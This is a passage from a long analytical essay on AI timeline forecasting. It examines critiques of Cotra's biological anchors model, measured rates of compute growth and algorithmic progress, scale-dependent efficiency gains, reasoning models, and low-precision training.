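Sound reasoning can also produce forecasts that always put AGI the same number of years away. Suppose AGI depends on a discovery that has a 2.3% chance of being made each year. The median wait is then about thirty years, and it will still be about thirty years next year if nobody has made the discovery. A forecaster who believed this would give the same estimate of the wait every year until AGI arrived, and could be perfectly calibrated.

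This defence works better for people who think an idea is missing than for compute-based forecasters. If the compute requirement stays the same and computing power grows as expected, the distance to AGI should shrink every year. It can stay constant only if growth is slower than expected or the forecaster raises the requirement. Both can happen to an honest forecaster, and both happened to some extent to Moravec. They become harder to excuse if they keep AGI equally far away decade after decade.

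Since 2022, the gap between when a forecast is made and when it predicts AGI has shrunk quickly. The AI Impacts median moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Cotra had already cut her gap from 30 years to 18, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now put AI that can replace the best AI researchers about one year away. Platt's law would give 2056 for a forecast made today, but even Erdil, who expects a much longer wait than the AI Futures Project's forecasters, has a median of 2040 for full automation.

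Yudkowsky predicted that two years before the end of the world, somebody would still publish a biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away. That could easily come true, since one such forecaster would be enough, but it would be weak evidence about forecasters in general.

The recent fall in the median forecast rules out a fixed gap of thirty years, but people may still choose dates that sound reasonable, since opinions about what sounds reasonable can also change. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and its release probably made shorter timelines seem respectable to many researchers as well as giving them new evidence. The median doesn't show how much each effect contributed. Cotra's revision is easier to judge because she gave her reasons. Among other things, she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative and put more weight on models that learn from quick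 feedback.

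## Whether the dates come from evidence or from chosen parameters

The changes in Cotra's 2022 revision moved her median by ten years, and she attributed most of them to thinking more and talking to people rather than to events in the world. If a forecaster can move a date that far without measuring anything, the date may mostly reflect what the forecaster already found plausible. Critics have made this charge about the weights on the anchors, the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper, and growth rates that Cotra entered as single numbers.

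### Weights that nobody measured

Cotra said openly that the weights are judgements. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed a draft in April 2020, objected to the averaging itself. The anchors all estimate the same quantity and contradict one another, and Roodman wanted to know how they could be reconciled, as his summary in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* explains. Someone with several independent measurements of one quantity would normally multiply their probability distributions together. For two bell curves with means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, the product has

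mean = (m₁/v₁ + m₂/v₂) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂)

Suppose the short-horizon anchor is centred on 10^31.5 FLOP and the long-horizon anchor on 10^37.5 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. Multiplying the two distributions gives a single peak at 10^34.5 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude. Averaging them gives the same centre, but with a dip there instead of a peak and a standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude.

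Several readers replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will look like, not measurements. Short-horizon and long-horizon training can't both be the right description, they argued, so multiplying the anchors makes no sense. This answers Roodman's mathematical objection well, but it also means that the weights are Cotra's probabilities for the hypotheses, which is what the critics objected to.

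Alexander defended Bio Anchors on Astral Codex Ten by arguing that the extreme anchors cancel out. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* compares this to a government economist who gives a sensible central forecast for growth, but whose bottom tenth depends on the Second Coming and top tenth on helpful aliens. The two extremes might cancel, but a prime minister would still stop trusting the economist.

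In his first review, Alexander was suspicious of how well the anchors agreed. Four of the six gave dates within twenty years of 2050, as did the forecasting site Metaculus. Much of this agreement results from exponential growth in compute. The genome anchor's 10^33 FLOP and the long-horizon anchor's 10^37.5 differ by a factor of about 30,000, but when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, they are only eight years apart. Such growth would put almost any set of guesses within a few decades of each other, so the agreement is poor evidence either that the anchors are right or that Cotra fudged them.

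### Cheaper chips

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole model is a wrapper around one assumption, that Moore's law will continue. Moore's law is strictly about the number of transistors on a chip, but here it means that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If that continues for long enough, developers can afford any amount of computing, even enough to rerun evolution.

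To show this, nostalgebraist compared the model's results under different limits on how much cheaper hardware becomes. If the price of computing falls by about seven orders of magnitude, as Cotra assumes, the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is 78%. If it falls by just under three orders of magnitude, the chance is 52%. If chips never get cheaper, it is 34%.

Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth first. That comparison seems too generous to the forecast, since nobody had to choose a number for the meteor. A better reply is that the result changes gradually, by about six percentage points per order of magnitude, because Cotra spread the requirement over roughly twenty orders of magnitude.

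Still, more than half of the 78% depends on cheaper chips, so nostalgebraist's criticism is a fairly strong objection to the forecast for 2100. It is a weaker objection to the nearer dates, which depend more on higher spending. On Cotra's settings, effective compute in the largest run grows by about ten orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2040, with 5.3 from higher spending and 2.4 each from cheaper chips and better methods.

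### Growth rates without error bars

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a forum post from February 2022, points out that Cotra gave the compute requirement a full probability distribution but used point estimates for chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending. The published curve therefore omits uncertainty about those three trends, even though she called her estimates of them "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the anchors.

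The commenter also thought the chip forecast was too fast. The price of computing had lately been halving about every 3.5 years, rather than the 2.5 years Cotra assumed, and the commenter gave only a 20% chance of a lasting return to a faster trend. One reader added that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends continued from 2020, when TSMC opened a $17 billion factory, a single factory would cost as much as the entire world produces in a year by about 2080.

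Correcting both problems would make the forecast later and much less certain. Before 2020 the commenter had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and saw no reason to change that view much. The published curve is fairly close to that view anyway, with about 70% of its probability between 2031 and 2100, or 11 to 80 years after the report. Alexander reacted similarly in 2022, writing that the result was too close to what he already believed for him to worry about updating. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky describes Bio Anchors as a tool for informing people's timelines. This criticism doesn't refute that modest claim, though many readers remembered only the median.

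Another reader pointed out that more uncertainty should also raise the chance of an early date. Suppose the requirement is exactly 10^35 FLOP and effective compute is equally likely to grow twofold, 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year. Transformative AI would then arrive 38, 21 or 11 years after 2020. The median wait is 21 years, the same as with 3.6-fold growth alone, but the chance of arrival by about 2031 rises from zero to one in three.

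The commenter was right that the curve was too narrow, but wrong about the direction of the correction. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety lab Apollo Research also criticised the point estimates, and predicted the direction better. He expected algorithmic progress to be faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

### Changing one input at a time

To find out how much a chosen number matters, change it, leave everything else alone and see how far the date moves. In the stripped-down example,

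wait = log₁₀(R / C) / log₁₀(g)

where R is the requirement of 10^35 FLOP, C is GPT-3's 3 × 10^23, and g is the yearly growth in effective compute. An error of three orders of magnitude in R, which moves the date by 5.4 years at 3.6-fold growth, moves it by only 2.9 years at 10.7-fold.

Errors in g shift the forecast date more than errors in the requirement do, because they compound every year until the requirement is met. Raising g from 3.6 to 10.7 has the same effect on the date as lowering the requirement by a factor of about 200,000.

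In his 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander made several changes of his own at once. He dropped the genome anchor and gave the other five equal weight. He cut the ceiling on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, and had chip prices halve every 3.5 years. He also sped up algorithmic progress, so that the compute requirement halved every 1.5 years. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, and Alexander concluded that the changes didn't do much. But some of them had opposing effects. Faster algorithms more than made up for slower chips, for example, so the trial couldn't show how much either mattered.

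### What the measurements changed

By 2025, enough data existed to replace some of the guesses. John Crox's report card on Davidson's model, which Astral Codex Ten used in its 2026 review of Bio Anchors, compared the assumed growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and on the price of a FLOP, but they hadn't allowed for longer training runs, which also added compute. Physical compute in the largest runs grew 3.6-fold a year, compared with about 2.8-fold in the forecasts.

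Algorithmic progress was much further off, at about threefold a year against an assumed 1.3-fold. Putting the measured rates into the example one at a time gives the following waits. (It is a coincidence that forecast growth in effective compute and measured growth in physical compute are both 3.6-fold.)

| Change to the example | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
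| None | 3.6-fold | 21 years |
| Requirement 1,000 times higher | 3.6-fold | 26 years |
| Requirement 1,000 times lower | 3.6-fold | 15 years |
| Measured growth in physical compute | 4.7-fold | 17 years |
| Measured algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Both measured rates | 10.7-fold | 11 years |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between forecast and measured growth. Alexander says that correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought Bio Anchors very close to current forecasts. This is consistent with the example, where that correction removes eight of the ten years.

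### One study of image recognition

Cotra had very little evidence for her estimate of algorithmic progress. In the report she wrote that, of its four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress." Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, which covered six models. As a check, she noted that between 1996 and 2017, the time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months.

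Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, published by Katja Grace in 2013. Cotra didn't examine it in detail because most of it predated deep learning and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. Paul Christiano, who knew the study, thought it was consistent with the compute needed for a fixed result halving every 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then made her estimate slower than Hernandez and Brown's, partly because a transformative model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She warned that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would want to adjust the figure the other way.

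Cotra's adjustment caused a little less than half of the error, and the rest came from Hernandez and Brown's study. Their halving time of 16 months corresponds to growth of about 1.7-fold a year. Using it without adjustment would have cut the wait in the example from 21 years to 17, whereas the measured rate cuts it to 13. Even the fastest rate Cotra cited, a halving every 13 months, gives a wait of 16 years.

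Alexander's explanation is that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on how hard the task is. By 2019, matching a 2012 image classifier was easy and researchers had already found most of the big savings, but there was still plenty of room for improvement at the frontier. (It's a further question whether algorithmic progress has a single rate at all.)

This makes it harder to believe that Cotra chose the rate to protect a respectable date, because none of the evidence she cited would have given a rate close to threefold a year. A sceptic could answer that if it had, she would have adjusted something else. Her 2022 revision shows that the model left room for that, but it's hard to see what evidence could refute such a suspicion.

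### One bad input, or a bad design

Alexander thinks the structure of Bio Anchors has held up, though one input was wrong. In his view, Cotra was right that AI would improve with effective compute and that effective compute would grow smoothly enough to extrapolate. Few people in 2020 expected AGI by 2030, so if correcting one or two numbers in a 2020 model produces a date that looks reasonable in 2026, the model's output must have depended on more than its author's opinion.

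A less flattering reading of the same facts is that the model's design was at fault, because a number that nobody had examined closely could decide the answer, and the model gave no error bars for it. The date depends heavily on growth, yet Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement, where errors matter less. She disclosed this, and nostalgebraist gave her credit for it but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things". Algorithmic progress turned out to matter most, though nostalgebraist had mentioned it only briefly, as a second example after Moore's law.

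The second reading better describes what went wrong in 2020. A formal sensitivity analysis would have identified algorithmic progress as crucial, but it wouldn't have fixed the forecast. If Cotra had tried every rate in Christiano's range of 13 to 36 months, the waits in the example would have run from 16 to 21 years, which still excludes the 13 years implied by the measured rate. Fixing the forecast required measuring progress in language models, and when Cotra was writing, she knew of no study that had done so.

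Cotra could justify publishing a date in Bio Anchors, but should have shown how much that date moved with the growth rate. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* recalls writing a report in 2015 on the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so the commenter left out the number and drew a flowchart of possible developments instead. That was sensible, because a thousandfold error makes an estimate of market size useless. The same error in a compute requirement shifts the forecast date by only several years, provided the growth rate is right.

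### Rerunning the model with hindsight

Comparing the forecast growth rates with later data is a fair test, because Cotra and Davidson gave specific numbers and Epoch AI measured the actual rates. The forecasts did well on spending and prices but badly on methods.

The 2030 date that Crox got by rerunning Davidson's model is weaker evidence. AGI has not arrived, so for now the date can only be compared with opinion. Alexander said in February 2026 that it matched the mood at the time, but opinion has moved since then, and 2030 already looks late compared with the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

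Crox changed the compute requirement in Davidson's model as well as using measured growth rates. The interactive version of the model originally gave 2040 for full automation of the economy, and the new growth rates alone moved that only to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, this implies that full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 methods, instead of 10^36. Lowering the requirement by itself gives 2032, and making both changes gives late 2028. Crox's scenarios run from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

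The rerun therefore no longer uses the requirement that Davidson took from Cotra. The growth rates now come from measurement, and the new requirement starts from observations of real AI systems, which are a better basis than nematodes. But the requirement still depends on the 2.5%, which is the forecaster's judgement. Crox thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data.

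A stricter test would use predictions that Crox made before the results were known. In the central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 and half of them by the end of 2027. Forecasters could check both figures within about a year if they can agree on how to count the tasks.

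## Whether a compute requirement survives a change of method

Cotra defined the compute requirement in terms of 2020 methods, and Davidson's model, which Crox reran, defines it in terms of 2022 methods. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, Vanessa Kosoy asked what such a figure means. Perhaps 2020 methods would stop improving with more compute before they produced transformative AI, unless the amount of compute were truly astronomical. In that case, 10^35 FLOP is not a real requirement that later methods could reduce.

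The usual scaling law includes an error term, E, that no amount of scale removes. If a job needs an error below E, no amount of compute will be enough for the method to do it.

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and said that Cotra gave it about even odds. He had written a post imagining what people could have built in 2020 with that much compute, such as a giant successor to the StarCraft program AlphaStar. This gives the figure a meaning, but one that depends on what counts as a 2020 method. A developer who could only enlarge GPT-3 might reach a point where more compute stopped helping, while one who could also use the compute to evolve artificial brains would have a fallback that presumably works in the end, at something like the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. But Cotra put most of her weight on brain-sized networks trained with the methods of the day. Kosoy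 saw no reason why such a network should perform like a brain, or why its replacement should follow the same formula.

### Old methods on more compute

Cotra assumed that better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years, and Yudkowsky suggested checking this against the past. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that if the assumption had held earlier, researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with methods from before 2017 and about twice the compute. They could also have played Go at a professional level with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top professional in 2016. Yudkowsky thought neither was plausible.

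Nobody has run either test, but there is evidence about both. Before 2017 the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that LSTMs needed 20 to 50 times as much compute as transformers to perform equally well, for training runs of around 10^19 FLOP. Two other estimates for about that period are 60 and 77 times. So an LSTM with twice the compute would have fallen far short of GPT-2.

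The best Go programs before AlphaGo used a kind of tree search that dates from 2006 and had been refined for nearly ten years. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against these and other programs, and that it still won most games after giving the strongest of them four free moves. Three or four doublings of computing power would hardly have closed that gap. The older programs also learned so little that they would have had little use for the compute that went into training AlphaGo.

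These results count more clearly against Cotra's slow rate than against using a rate at all. At threefold a year, which is closer to recent measurements, progress multiplies to a factor of 9 over two years and 59,000 over ten. It's much harder to be sure that a 2006 Go program with 59,000 times AlphaGo's compute would still have lost. The GPT-2 test fails even at the faster rate, because the transformer arrived all at once and a yearly average spreads its effect over many years.

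Mark Xu, then a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, proposed a model that fits most of Yudkowsky's examples. Each algorithm has a range in which extra compute improves its performance, beyond which returns fall steeply. At compute levels within an old algorithm's range, a new one may do only slightly better. New algorithms matter mainly because their range is wider, so performance can keep rising with compute. Xu therefore credited hardware with most of the gain from a wider range, even though the new algorithm made the hardware useful.

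On this view, it doesn't matter that 2020 methods would have levelled off, as long as someone finds the next method in time. Kosoy replied that this assumes a smooth relation between compute and performance across a series of very different algorithms, and asked why that relation should hold. Kosoy thought Xu's model could support the brain as an upper limit on the compute needed, if evolution had found about the best algorithm that people could find. But Kosoy thought it couldn't support the anchors with most of the weight, because they extend the formula for current networks well past the point where Xu expected a new method to take over.

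Xu conceded that the initial estimate of the requirement might be badly wrong, much as an estimate in 1950s watts would be. But he defended the conversion from each year's compute into 2020 compute, which he expected to follow a predictable curve.

### Fritz and Stockfish

Chess is a cleaner test than Go because people can run old programs on new computers and new programs on slow ones. In the same thread, Paul Christiano discussed a comparison, based on measurements by Michael Hippke, between Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, and Stockfish 8, a much later program. He avoided the newest versions of Stockfish because they contain a neural network, and he wanted to exclude training compute.

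With the later software, a team could have won in 1995 using about one-fiftieth of the compute Fritz used. With later hardware and the old software, it could have won for far less than a thousandth of the money. By this measure, hardware contributed several times as much to chess as software did. But software looks far more important if the goal is to match the best programs of 2015, because more compute won't bring the old programs up to that standard.

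Both comparisons use the same programs, so it may seem odd that they disagree. Write S_old(C) and S_new(C) for the strength each program reaches with compute C. The saving from new software at a given strength s is

(compute at which S_old = s) / (compute at which S_new = s)

No single number describes how much better the software became, because how many times more compute the old program needs than the new one depends on the strength they have to reach. At the strength of the 1995 champion, it needs 50 times as much. At higher strengths the ratio grows, because the old program's curve flattens and its compute requirement rises much faster than the new program's. Above the old program's ceiling the ratio is undefined, because no amount of compute gets the old program to that strength.

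Another commenter made a similar point with a toy formula. Suppose, ignoring constants, that a program's strength is ln(ln C) + t, where t is time and stands for better software. If compute grows as e^t, strength is ln t + t, and it improves at a rate of

1/t + 1

The first term comes from hardware and the second from software. Hardware contributes more until t = 1 and software does after that, though neither kind of progress has changed pace.

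The direction of comparison matters for Bio Anchors because it combines two comparisons that run in opposite directions. Hernandez and Brown asked how little compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which is like asking how little hardware Stockfish would have needed to win in 1995. The compute requirement is an estimate of what the methods of 2020 would need to reach a level nobody has reached, which is like asking how much hardware Fritz would need to play at the level of 2015. Dividing that requirement by a rate based on Hernandez and Brown's comparison is safe only if newer methods save about the same factor of compute at every level of performance.

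Effective compute can still be useful as an index. Economists who report that real incomes have risen eightfold since 1900 link many short comparisons, each between years that had mostly the same goods. Their figure doesn't imply that eight average incomes would have bought antibiotics in 1900. A forecaster can link yearly gains in the same way, each measured on the best models of the time, without claiming that 2020 methods could ever have produced transformative AI. The requirement then has to be in the same units as the index. The AI Futures Project's model comes close to this, because it extrapolates from how recent AI systems have improved on benchmarks. A comparison with the brain doesn't meet this condition, because it gives a literal amount of computation.

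### A method that improves with scale

An old method doesn't need a ceiling for the saving to change. Suppose its error falls as C^−0.05 and a new method's error falls as C^−0.06, and that the two are equally good at 10^18 FLOP. The old method then matches a new-method run of C FLOP if it has

10^18 × (C / 10^18)^(0.06/0.05)

so the new method multiplies the value of compute by (C / 10^18)^0.2.

| FLOP used with the new method | FLOP the old method would need | Multiplier |
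|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 0.25 |
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^21 | 4 × 10^21 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 16 |
| 10^30 | 2.5 × 10^32 | 250 |

A researcher who tried the new method at 10^15 FLOP would find it worse than the old one and might drop it. Josephson gives real examples of changes that help at scale but do little or hurt in small models.

The saving also depends on which method's compute is the starting point. The new method can match a 10^24 FLOP run of the old method with 10^23 FLOP, a tenfold saving, but the table gives a factor of 16 for a new-method run of 10^24 FLOP.

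Suppose the frontier training run grows 3.6-fold a year and nobody invents anything else. The multiplier then grows by a factor of 3.6^0.2, or about 29% a year. Someone who compared each year's best model with the old method would report steady algorithmic progress, even though the yearly increase came entirely from larger training runs.

A forecaster can also go wrong by assuming the multiplier is the same at every scale. If transformative AI needs 10^35 FLOP with the old method, it needs only about 1.5 × 10^32 with the new one, a reduction of nearly 700-fold. A forecaster who instead applied the factor of 16 from a run of 10^24 FLOP would estimate about 6 × 10^33, some 40 times too high. With physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, the forecast would be almost three years too late.

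### Small transformers and smaller LSTMs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues investigated whether real algorithmic progress is like this by rebuilding eleven years of improvements in language models piece by piece. They were trying to account for an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency.

In the first set of experiments, they took a small modern transformer and replaced one part at a time with an older version. The parts included the activation function, the way the model tracks word order, the normalization of signals between layers, and the optimizer, which decides how each training step changes the parameters. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the replacements increased it by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers,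 predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Multiplying published gains can therefore overestimate progress, because improvements often overlap.

The second set of experiments tested whether the gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each family. At a fairly high loss, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss, which takes a larger run to reach, it needed 29 times less. They also built a "retro" transformer without four of the later refinements. Its loss fell along nearly the same slope as the modern transformer's, so those refinements help by about the same factor at any scale.

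To account for larger models, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | yes |
| Chinchilla's division between model size and data | 3.7-fold | yes |
| All other changes | 2.6-fold | no |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total, but the total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. The difference might come from better data, untested innovations, or an error in the slopes. For someone training at only 10^16 FLOP, methods might have improved 20-fold over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

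The slopes are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs all used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude past the data. It also reports that the paper's first version gave a total of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The larger scale can explain only part of the difference from 3,360, so the estimate depends heavily on small changes in the fit. LSTMs might also scale better if people had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent tuning transformers. The finding that the gap widens with scale looks more reliable than any particular factor, because it appears within the range of the experiments and Kaplan's 2020 scaling study found something similar.

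### One yearly rate

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which baseline forecasters choose. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each larger than the last. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its yearly rate of progress against them is zero. Both figures are correct, so someone could go on measuring rapid progress against an old baseline even if no new method improved on current models.

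Agreement among published rates can hide this. Steven Byrnes lists three in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One comes from Epoch AI's study of the compute needed to reach a set performance, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the falling price of open models after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The three figures don't measure the same thing, so their agreement means less than it seems to.

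Other measurements differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability has been falling 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how the trends are averaged. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, in part because later developers can train on a stronger model's output. In computer vision, Erdil found that the time for the compute requirement to halve could be anywhere from 4 to 25 months.

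Epoch AI's own survey found estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guesses about tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. In the simplified example, where the requirement is 10^35 FLOP and physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that range puts transformative AI between 2025 and 2033. The earliest date has already passed, so either progress was slower than fiftyfold a year or 10^35 was too low.

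Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress. That seems right while budgets keep growing at their usual pace, because the part of progress that comes from scale continues as before. If budget growth slows, or if AI researchers have to make progress without more chips, the past rate would be too high a forecast, by an amount that depends on how much of past progress came from scale.

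### From GPT-4o to o3

Gundlach and colleagues stopped at 2023, just before the shift to reasoning models. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that developers make these models by training an ordinary base model further.

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's capability index. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores from time to time, and one of its lists has o3 at 147. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect because developers measure the loss before that stage begins.

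At about 15 index points for each tenfold increase in compute, 22 points correspond to roughly 30 times the compute. The first full reasoning model, o1, scored 143, which by the same rule corresponds to an 11-fold increase in compute over GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* stresses that o1 didn't reach its score through much more training compute, and estimates the gain at about tenfold. These figures are consistent with each other, but they aren't independent, since they all rest on Epoch AI's data.

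A factor of 30 is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a little over two and a half years of growth in physical compute. A forecaster could divide the old requirement by 30, make the predicted date earlier and keep the rest of the model. By this calculation, reasoning was a modest change to the trend.

Individual tasks give a different impression. On Chollet's first puzzle benchmark, perhaps a hundredfold growth in training compute had barely moved the scores before o3 reached 76%. Multiplying GPT-4o's compute by 30 would almost certainly not have produced that score. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that reinforcement learning can count as an efficiency gain, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it, but that it also made advanced mathematics and long programming tasks possible, which had been far out of reach for GPT-4. As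 with chess, the new method saves a moderate amount of compute on tasks the old method could do, but there is no sensible way to put a figure on the saving for tasks it couldn't.

The new method also uses compute of its own. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that reinforcement learning improves with scale much as pretraining does, and that o3 used about ten times more compute than its predecessor, in training and while answering. So part of the factor of 30 comes from compute that a count of pretraining FLOP leaves out.

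### A step or a steeper line

How much reasoning models change forecast dates depends on whether they brought a one-off gain or a lasting, faster rate of progress. In April 2026, Epoch AI found both a jump and, after it, a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The exception was WeirdML, a benchmark that allows five attempts at writing working code without outside tools, which showed no acceleration, though its data cover only about a year before reasoning models.

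A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued that the speed-up might soon end, because companies were quickly raising their spending on reinforcement learning from a low level to that of pretraining, an increase they could make only once. If progress then returned to its old pace, the speed-up would have brought the trend forward by less than a year.

In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and attributed the industry's 2024 acceleration to OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not start improving faster that year, but they sped up similarly in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, so the two doublings do not compound into a fourfold increase at the frontier. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up because it made the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning later, while others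 credit AI that helps with programming.

OpenAI's own record doesn't fit a simple doubling very well:

| Model | Date | Capability score | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 127 | close to GPT-4's |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 to 149 | about the same |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 | little changed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | falling since early 2026 |

OpenAI's score rose by 20 points or more in the first 11 months, then by only 3 to 5 in the next eight, which is about the pace of models without reasoning. The uncertainty is large (GPT-5.2's true score could be anywhere from 149 to 157), and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 by November 2025. Still, until something else changed in 2026, the effect of reasoning at OpenAI looks more like a large one-time gain than a permanently faster rate of improvement.

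That change was in pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers the ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports the score of 166 that followed.

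If gw is right, this partly supports and partly undermines Xu's picture of one method taking over as another runs out. A new method did arrive while pretraining had stalled, and progress continued. But pretraining hadn't run out, because it improved again as soon as OpenAI got it working. The two methods now add to each other. OpenAI's chief scientist goes further in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describing the other techniques as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces.

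Results from 2023 to 2025 are hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim. By this measure, GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining and from reasoning. A change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* finds a similar pattern in models with downloadable weights. When pretraining loss stays the same, their capability scores still rise about half as fast as the best such models improve overall. Gains outside pretraining therefore seem to have continued after the first jump, at least for these developers. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) makes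 the narrower claim that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

So after the shift to reasoning, a requirement stated as a target loss no longer held, while one stated in effective compute still held with a correction of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which nobody could have supplied in early 2024. When the transformer arrived, its advantage over the LSTM was similar, equivalent to 20 to 77 times the compute. On these figures, each of the two big changes of method since 2017 was worth between two and three and a half years of growth in physical compute at the time. The transformer's advantage has since grown with every larger run.

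## Whether a FLOP is worth the same everywhere

Measuring a new method's value in years of compute growth assumes that a FLOP is worth the same everywhere. But two training runs with the same FLOP total can produce models of different quality and take very different amounts of chip time and money. Most of these differences are too small to matter much in a long-range forecast, but converting the brain's computation into FLOP on chips introduces one that is large enough to matter.

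### Precision and speed

A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less exact, and a FLOP count doesn't reflect the difference. NVIDIA's recent chips are rated to do 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit. But NVIDIA's *Using NVFP4 Low-Precision Model Training for Higher Throughput Without Losing Accuracy* reports that real training ran only 1.33 times as fast with 8 bits as with 16, and 1.59 times as fast with 4.

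Some of that gain goes back in lost quality. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, trained models on a trillion tokens in both formats. With their best recipe, the 4-bit runs finished with a training loss about 0.8% higher for one model and 1.2% higher for another. If loss falls as C^−0.05, roughly what Kaplan found in 2020, a developer would get the same result by cutting compute by 15 to 21%. That leaves a real speed-up of about 1.3, no better than 8 bits. (NVIDIA saw no clear drop in benchmark scores, so this may be too harsh.)

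Developers may not be able to reduce numerical precision much further. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens, and they had to keep the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. New formats have also been slow to spread, taking three to four years according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025).

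Chips also spend much of their time waiting, for data or for each other. Engineers measure this with utilisation, the share of top speed that goes into useful arithmetic:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / peak FLOP per second

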